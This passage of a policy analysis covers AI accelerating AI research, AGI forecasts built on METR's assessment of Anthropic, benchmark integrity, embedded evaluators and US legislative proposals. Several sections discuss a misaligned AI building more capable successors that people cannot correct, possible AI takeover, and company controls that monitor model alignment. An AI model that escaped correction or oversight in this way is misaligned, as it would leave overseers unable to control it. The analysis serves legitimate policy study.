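If AI makes researchers 2.83 times as productive and compute stays the same, research goes 1.77 times as fast. For research to go twice as fast, researchers would have to be 3.5 times as productive. Because limited compute holds back the speedup, overall progress can look modest even when AI already does most of the coding. Kwa thinks Anthropic would have to automate over 90% of its coding before it reached a twofold speedup of this kind.

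The formula can also help test what staff say about their own productivity. In a March 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, the median estimate was a fourfold gain in output, which by the formula would make research 2.1 times as fast. But in April the company described the acceleration due to AI as "well short" of a doubling. Either one of those figures is wrong or they measure different things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI helped as much as a fourfold speedup on all of the staff's work would have. In a broader survey by METR (2026), people reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to twofold gain in the value of their work. By the formula, a twofold gain in labour would make research about 1.5 times as fast.

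### What forecasters built on METR's estimate

Five days after METR's assessment came out, the AI Futures Project published new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which take METR's figures to mean that AI currently speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. (Counting 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or 1.74.) That is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Daniel Kokotajlo's, had given a speedup that large by November less than a 4% chance.

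They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. The term means roughly that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August, Kokotajlo had given such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

| Method | Date for the superhuman AI researcher |
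| --- | --- |
| Extend recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's chart of how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed per index point | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
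| Keep only the runs of their own model that reach 1.7 by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all the methods depend on the same METR estimate or on data that Anthropic chose to publish. Davidson's model gives its date only if AI progress can keep accelerating through better software alone, which is one of the main points people dispute.

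The last method relies on a model's unusual runs, which may be wrong about the future. The model gave a 4% chance to an event that seems to have happened, so the model itself may be badly wrong. Filtering for 1.7 also treats a rough figure as exact. If the overall speedup is between 1.3 and 3, the same calculation puts the part due to AI between about 1.2 and 2.4. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had failed but reached no strong conclusion. They found that adding a lower figure of 1.2 for May 2026 pushes the date back, because it makes recent growth less steep.

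Cotra reached a similar date by asking how much AI must help individual researchers if the overall pace of progress has doubled. Training compute also contributes to that progress and hasn't accelerated, so methods must be improving more than twice as fast as before, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Improving methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in methods. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts it at four- to ninefold. Because researchers find the easiest ideas first, they also need more and more help to keep up the new pace, which raises the estimate to about tenfold.

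Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which fits well, but this is weak confirmation because people have badly misjudged AI's effect on their own work. Cotra's figure is much higher than the 3.5 that Kwa associates with a doubling, mainly because Kwa applies the doubling to research, while Cotra applies it to capabilities as a whole.

Cotra then supposes that further gains in capability speed up researchers more, so each gain comes sooner than the last. If the first gain takes six months and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before, an endless series of gains would take 20 months in total. With numbers like these, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. If each gain instead takes as long as the one before, because the problems get harder as fast as the AI gets better, progress continues at its new pace without accelerating.

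Other forecasters have also changed their views. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. Many others remain sceptical. Mowshowitz changed his own view only a little, because he already believed the people at the labs who had been describing the same acceleration for some time. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. These changes of mind are mostly responses to one estimate from one company, which limits how much they support an early date.

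### Does faster AI research lead to AGI?

METR (2026) notes that people use "recursive self-improvement" in very different ways. Some apply it to any case of AI helping to improve AI, which is already happening, while others reserve it for a much stronger feedback loop. Evidence that AI is helping to improve AI therefore doesn't establish the stronger loop.

Davidson, who works at the research organisation Forethought, separates two conclusions that people draw from METR's assessment. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, finds strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research. He finds only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating without more compute. That depends on a loop with three steps:

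1. Better AI provides more research labour. Davidson thinks this effect is much stronger than he used to believe.
2. More labour produces more research. This is stronger than he thought, but a shortage of compute for experiments could still limit it.
3. More research produces better AI. He has become only slightly more optimistic about this.

Economists expect a bottleneck at the second step. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses a formula in which a number ρ describes how much research depends on having both labour and compute. The more negative ρ is, the less extra labour helps when compute is fixed. If the two inputs have equal weight, even unlimited labour can speed up progress by at most a factor of 2^(−1/ρ).

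| ρ | Most that unlimited labour could speed up software progress |
| --- | --- |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.5 | 4 times |
| −1 | 2 times |

If methods are already improving 2.5 times as fast, as Cotra estimates, the last row can't be right, but the middle row could be. In that case, it would take a 14-fold gain in labour to reach 2.5, which is close to what Anthropic's staff report, and the speed-up could never exceed 4. We therefore can't tell from present data whether the acceleration is just beginning or is already much of the way to its limit.

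Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding would be very useful evidence on this question, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Davidson also suggests that many new methods may only work in larger training runs, in which case progress would slow if compute stopped growing. Even without a runaway loop, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

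AI that is excellent at AI research might still be poor at other work. Reed (2026), in *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, argues that automating AI research wouldn't necessarily lead to superintelligence in every field. One reason for doubt is that training AI to do each job might take millions of examples of people doing it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of such data would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it. METR's figures are of little help here because they cover only well-specified tasks, while most definitions of AGI include much work that nobody can grade automatically.

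### Who controls the benchmarks?

A benchmark is a better check on a company if the company can't influence it. OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath benchmark, and Epoch AI, which built it, gave OpenAI access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score for o3. Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems, and set out to withhold some of them from OpenAI. No one has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders can't easily verify a verbal promise, and a developer that can read the problems learns which skills to work on even if it doesn't train on them.

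A company can also choose which model to enter. In April 2025 Meta submitted an unreleased version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, to LMArena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It came second, but the public version later ranked about 30 places lower.

Independent testers also need the companies. METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but several AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Keeping test questions private and testing the released version of a model would prevent the problems with FrontierMath and Llama, but outsiders would still need access to a company to learn how its research is going.

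### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei and Sam Altman said in September 2026 that they supported giving independent evaluators access like an employee's, as Chan and Huamani reported. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff such access. According to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, the company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. For the assessment published in November, it could redact any non-public information. Whether limiting Anthropic to narrow redactions makes a real difference will depend on how much METR can publish next time. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

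OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI allows them to publish independently, but it can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay matters more when models improve quickly, since the company may have replaced the model by the time the assessment is published.

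METR negotiated the right to disclose that a company has redacted material and whether METR's conclusions depend on it. The public knows from such a disclosure that most of the key evidence about Anthropic is missing. Readers would learn more if two teams produced separate estimates from the same confidential data, because readers could then see whether the teams agreed without seeing the data. OpenAI's four assessors may never examine the same question, because each works within its own agreed scope.

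## How should policymakers weigh forecasts of near-term AGI?

Governments have to make decisions about AI before anyone knows when AGI will arrive, because some measures they might want take years to set up. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may lock in ineffective or harmful rules, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

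Fewer policy decisions depend on exact dates than the public debate suggests. Under almost any forecast, a government can justify cheap measures that are useful anyway, such as independent testing. Only the case for expensive or restrictive measures, such as a limit on AI development, depends much on whether AGI is three or thirty years away.

### What the safety report concludes about 2030

The safety report makes no policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or stop, continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically. They illustrate these possibilities with four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

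| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human support | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off around 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can't reliably learn new skills | The discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that does many month-long digital tasks | Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on chips |
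| Progress accelerates | Matches or exceeds people at cognitive work and learns on the job | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Only the last scenario would count as AGI under most definitions. The scenarios have no probabilities, so a policymaker can use them to test a plan but not to decide how much to spend on it.

Bengio and colleagues do cite probabilities from a pilot study that asked a related question, whether AI might soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When forecasters assumed that AI does better than human researchers on month-long research projects, their estimates rose to 18%. These were presumably the superforecasters, since 18% would be a fall for the experts. A planner can use a conditional forecast like this to see how much a particular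 milestone should change the plan.

The evidence in the safety report stops in December 2025, and some of it is already out of date. Experts it cites gave even odds that AI would score 75% on FrontierMath problems by 2030, but the top score reached 94% in September 2026. The report also projected that AI would do hours-long software tasks with 80% success by 2027–2028, and METR measured a horizon of just over three hours in May 2026. AI systems already do much of what the "stalls" scenario describes for 2030. Progress could still stall, but now at a higher level.

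### Which signals deserve weight

Sarma and colleagues rank six kinds of evidence about AGI by robustness, meaning how consistent and independent each kind is. They don't claim that robust evidence predicts a particular date. The last column compares their ranking with evidence from other sources.

| Signal | Robustness | Reason for caution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in computing resources | High | Outsiders seem to have overestimated the compute behind recent Claude models |
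| Investment | High | A company may invest heavily on a small chance of AGI |
| Forecasts moving earlier | High | Forecasters read the same evidence and influence one another |
| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | The laws predict loss much better than abilities |
| Particular dates for AGI | Low | No forecaster has a track record on AGI |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Experts disagree about how fast AI will spread |

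The high rating for the direction of forecasts seems generous. In 2025, several well-known forecasters moved their dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again. Sarma and colleagues answer that a move from 2027 to 2030 makes little practical difference, and that the important change is from median forecasts of 2050 or later to much nearer ones. That is reasonable for a programme that takes ten years to build, but three years can matter a lot for a law that takes effect in 18 months.

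Their main advice is to use forecasts the way defence planners use scenarios. A government prepares for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because the war is plausible, would have severe consequences and require a lot of preparation. They want agencies to plan for an early arrival of AGI, among other contingencies, and to set triggers, which are observable events that would make the agencies reassess the plan.

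### Have the triggers gone off?

Sarma and colleagues' two example triggers were AI that completes multi-week software projects on its own and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. By December 2026, one could argue that both had happened.

AI has probably passed the first trigger for software that a program can check. Redwood Research estimated that the public models of March 2026 had even odds of finishing easily checked jobs that would take a person at least a month. On METR's broader set of tasks, the best models were at about one working week in November. If that figure doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach two weeks around March 2027 and three weeks around May. But these tasks have clear instructions. When OpenAI's agents worked alone on the company's real research, they completed only about a third of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Anyone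 who takes the trigger to mean dependable work would say that AI is still well short of it.

The second trigger is harder to judge because "half of AI research" could mean half the tasks, half the hours or half the value. Suppose researchers at a company used to spend half their time on code, and AI now does 90% of the coding. AI would then do 45% of their former work, just under the threshold. The same company would be far past the threshold if the measure were lines of code alone. If the measure is the most important research decisions, the trigger hasn't been met, since METR found that AI at Anthropic couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to those decisions on its own. The companies own most of the data needed to choose between these answers.

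A planner who has assumed that AGI is decades away should still do the reassessment now. It requires few resources, and both triggers are close enough that waiting for everyone to agree would defeat their purpose.

Sarma and colleagues warn against making triggers automatic "trip wires". AI has already passed professional exams and saturated difficult benchmarks without causing a dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people argue about what they mean once AI crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. Models can also cross thresholds quickly. In their list of indicators, written in early 2026, Sarma and colleagues described the best models as well below expert level on FrontierMath and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. By September, models had scored nearly full marks on FrontierMath and on ARC-AGI-3, the successor to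 ARC-AGI-2.

People can easily ignore a trigger that obliges nobody to act. A government could instead fix in advance who has to decide and by when, and leave the decision open. For example, if AI completes half of a set of software tasks that took people 80 hours when timed, a law might require the responsible agency to publish within 60 days whether it will tighten its testing rules, and why. Like a good forecasting question, a trigger needs a defined event, a source of data and someone to judge whether the event has happened.

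The agency would also need to make assessments often. Lifland and colleagues moved their main forecasts by a year or more in less than three months. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if AGI might arrive in the late 2020s.

### A worked decision

Suppose a country would lose 20 units of money if AGI arrived while it was unprepared, and a measure costing 1 unit would prevent the loss. If the probability of the loss is *p*, the measure saves 20*p* on average, so it is worth taking when *p* is above 5%. A measure that costs 8 units and prevents the same loss is worth taking only when *p* is above 40%. In general, the threshold for *p* is the measure's cost divided by the loss it prevents.

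Suppose for now that the loss is certain if AGI arrives before 2040. The median expert forecast on the LEAP panel implies a roughly 20% chance that it will. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Metaculus all have medians of 2033 or earlier, so their probabilities must be above 50%. Someone who thinks present methods are a dead end might say 2%.

| Chance of AGI before 2040 | Take the measure that costs 1? | Take the measure that costs 8? |
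| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | No | No |
| 20% | Yes | No |
| 60% | Yes | Yes |
| 90% | Yes | Yes |

Two people who put the chance of near-term AGI at 60% and 90% may disagree about whether it will come in 2028 or 2034, but they should make the same two decisions. The LEAP expert and Kokotajlo disagree only about the expensive measure. To decide on the cheap one, the government only has to judge whether the chance is above 5%, which is much easier than predicting a date.

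This calculation should use the probability that the measure prevents a loss, which is lower than the probability of AGI. If there is a 20% chance that AGI arrives, a 50% chance that it then causes the loss, and a 50% chance that the measure works, the probability of preventing a loss is 5%. At that probability, even the cheap measure would only recover its cost.

The government can also wait for a warning before it pays for the expensive measure. Suppose that there is a false alarm in 10% of cases where AGI doesn't arrive, that the measure works perfectly, and that AGI always causes the loss without it. The table shows the average total cost of each policy, including both the measure and any loss.

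| Chance of AGI | Act now | Never act | Wait, if 75% of warnings come in time | Wait, if 50% come in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 8 | 4 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 60% | 8 | 12 | 6.9 | 8.7 |

(For the first figure under waiting, the government pays 8 with a probability of 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 23%, and loses 20 with a probability of 0.2 × 0.25, or 5%. That is 1.84 + 1.)

At a forecast of 20%, waiting is best in both columns. At 60%, the government should act now unless the warnings are good. So for expensive measures, the quality of the warning can matter as much as the forecast. Raising the share of timely warnings from 50% to 75% saves 0.6 for someone with the 20% forecast. It saves 1.1 for someone with the 60% forecast, who would otherwise act now at a cost of 8. Both should be willing to pay something for better monitoring, even though they disagree about AGI.

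### Where the example breaks down

Nobody knows the costs this precisely. Sarma and colleagues list costs of premature regulation that are real but hard to measure, such as compliance work that large companies can afford and start-ups can't, barriers to open-source development, and research that people never begin. The loss is even less certain. If the loss is 2,000 rather than 20, the measure that costs 8 is worth taking at any probability above 0.4%, and no forecaster can tell 0.4% from 0.1% on a question like this. Sarma and colleagues point out that such reasoning can justify almost any amount of precaution.

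The example also treats a rule as a single payment. But a licensing system creates an agency and a profession of auditors, and they have reasons to keep it, as do companies that have already paid to comply. An expiry date would help, because supporters would have to argue for renewing the system. Doing nothing can also be irreversible, because a developer that publishes a model's weights (its parameters) can't recall them if the model turns out to be dangerous.

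Forecasts can also change what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation about chips became a target for the industry, and he later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A government that builds power stations for AI because it expects AGI in 2028 makes AGI in 2028 a little more likely. If it limits development instead, AGI may arrive later than predicted, and a forecast that was sound at the time will look wrong. In either case *p* depends on the decision, which is another reason to ask for conditional forecasts.

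### Which policies depend on a date

Sarma and colleagues separate investments that make sense under any timeline from strategies that make sense only under some. The table extends that distinction to six kinds of policy. Its classification of licensing and development limits is a judgment that goes beyond their text.

| Policy | How much it depends on AGI dates | What should decide the timing | Main risk of acting early |
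| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure of safety plans and incidents | Hardly at all | Start now | Paperwork, exposure of trade secrets |
| Independent evaluation | Hardly at all | Start now, since expertise takes years to build | Weak tests that reassure people wrongly |
| Security | Somewhat | What models can do, including unreleased ones | Cost and slower research |
| Worker support | Little for setting it up, more for its size | Observed job losses and wages | Help for the wrong workers |
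| Licensing | A good deal | The danger of the models it would cover | Protection for large companies, delays to useful products |
| Limits on development | Most of all | Strong evidence of severe danger or runaway progress | Lost benefits, rivals that don't stop |

Disclosure is the easiest policy to agree on. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, across American states and other countries, on making developers publish and follow safety frameworks. Sceptics can support this because it would produce evidence they also want.

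Sarma and colleagues advise governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines when planning for security. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, so governments need to test it before deployment. They also accept Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's point that how much a new capability helps an attacker depends on practical obstacles as well as the model.

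Governments can mostly adjust worker support in response to events, because they can measure job losses and wages. But extra unemployment insurance, retraining, and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs take years to legislate and set up. Retraining might still fail if AI quickly replaced a lot of office work, because there might not be enough comparable new jobs.

Governments can justify licensing without a forecast of AGI. If a model can already break into computer systems, a government might require approval for that reason alone. The case for licensing depends on when AGI will arrive only if the licence is meant to prevent dangers that no current model poses.

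Forecasts also affect how a law should specify which models it covers. Bengio and colleagues estimate that by 2030 developers might need 10 to 100 times less compute for the same capability. A rule that applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would already miss most of the Claude models released in 2026, if Anthropic's disclosure is right. A threshold based on tested capabilities would last longer, but it would take more work to apply because somebody has to test the models first.

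### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, advise governments to focus on resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They argue that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Restricting powerful models to a few companies, for example, would concentrate power and leave fewer people able to build defences.

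Bengio and colleagues also see a role for resilience, because other safeguards will probably fail some of the time. Their examples are stronger critical infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content, and institutions that can respond to new threats.

Policymakers don't need a date for AGI to decide whether to start upgrading cryptography now. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after new disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House said on 3 December that the companies' discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These statements are compatible, because replacing encryption across an economy takes years and the work has to begin before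 the threat is widespread.

Resilience works best against harms that are local or gradual enough for people to recover from, and would help much less against a sudden catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor's own reasons for expecting slow adoption also apply to defences. If hospitals and water companies take decades to reorganise around AI, they may be slow to protect themselves from it too. Resilience is therefore one of the measures governments should begin now, but they shouldn't assume it can replace the others.

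### The case for a pause

Lifland and colleagues want the opposite priority. They expect an AI that can replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, and they argue that companies are not on track to align such a system, or make it reliably pursue the aims they intend. If a company used a misaligned system to build its successors, each more capable than the last, people might not be able to correct the problem. They call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, or at least substantially slower development.

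The usual objection to a pause is that the country would lose its lead to a rival. Lifland and colleagues answer that China could probably steal the training method, and perhaps the model itself, so the lead from racing ahead may not last. This is a fair reply, but it is as much an argument for better security as for a pause.

Their case also depends on a date more than the case for any other policy does, and that date rests heavily on METR's largely confidential evidence about Anthropic. A policymaker who isn't convinced of the date can still take the argument seriously, since the worked example favours acting early when warnings are likely to come too late. Lifland and colleagues would say that the warning has already come.

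A short pause also sacrifices less than a long one, and a government can end it. A pause would be easier to defend if it had a fixed length, a list of things for companies to demonstrate in that time, and a way to check that rivals were complying.

### When the forecaster also wants something

AI companies often publish forecasts alongside requests to governments, as Anthropic did with its forecast of powerful AI. A forecast that AGI will arrive soon could also strengthen the case for safety rules that large companies can meet more easily than small ones. Lawmakers do listen to the industry. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) cites industry executives' warnings as a reason to act and welcomes the biggest companies' requests for regulation.

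A company's forecast can be correct even if it serves the company's interests, and some of the policies companies ask for may be good ones. A policymaker can check whether a policy would still be worthwhile if the probability of near-term AGI were half what the company claims. If so, the company's bias doesn't matter much. Otherwise, the government should get forecasts from people who gain nothing from the policy, and ask the company for the evidence behind its own. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose future they predict.

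### How American proposals handle the uncertainty

The Trump administration has relied mainly on voluntary measures. In June 2026 the president signed an executive order that asked developers to submit the most advanced models for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 29 September the White House announced an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

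On 3 December the companies agreed to dates for parts of the accord. The Jerusalem Post lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls that monitor its models' alignment.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls.
- By the same date, each "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board review whether it is complying.

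None of this depends on a forecast, and the companies can do it within weeks. But enforcement is weak because the accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes. A company that believed AGI was a year away would have the strongest reasons to relax the controls just when they mattered most.

Congress has moved more slowly. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee in the House but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Hashim and colleagues compare the three main proposals for frontier AI. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

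| Proposal | How it would handle uncertainty | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord | Companies run their own controls and hire auditors | Signed, voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations test models, with no binding federal safety standards | Proposed, no Republican backer |
| MONITOR Act | Each advanced model needs approval before release | Introduced on 3 December |
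| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside companies, and the regulator can limit growth in capabilities | Discussion draft, one Republican backer |

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a policy for when nobody knows what the right rules will be. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports the approach, argued in a statement published by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and freezing them won't work, because AI is hard to measure and develops faster than any law can change. He wants independent verifiers to compete and be accountable for results. This makes the system adaptable, but verifiers that depend on developers for business may be tempted to go easy on them.

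Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, each new model, rather than a date, would trigger a response. That works for dangers that begin when the public gets access to a model. It works less well for the risk that most worries Lifland and colleagues, a company automating its research, because the company would do so with models it hadn't released.

The SAFE AI Act would also cover internal use. The regulator could require a company to state and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities or its development inputs grow. It could also require meaningful human oversight, a power that Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. The bill would create these powers without saying that such limits are necessary now, and officials would decide when the evidence justifies using them. One of its sponsors, Sara Jacobs, describes it as "built to adapt as the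 technology changes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The SAFE AI Act's timetable is less adaptable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would begin only after 18 months. None of the three proposals is law, and any bill the current Congress doesn't pass will lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027. If the next Congress passed the SAFE AI Act by March, which would be very fast, most of it would apply from September 2028. That is at least eight months after the date by which Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace AI researchers. It is also just before the period in which Demis Hassabis expects AGI, and two decades before the LEAP experts' median forecast.

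The sponsors could reduce that dependence on dates by staggering when the requirements start. Reporting and independent evaluation are useful under any of these forecasts and could begin within a few months, while companies and the regulator used the 18 months to prepare for the other requirements.
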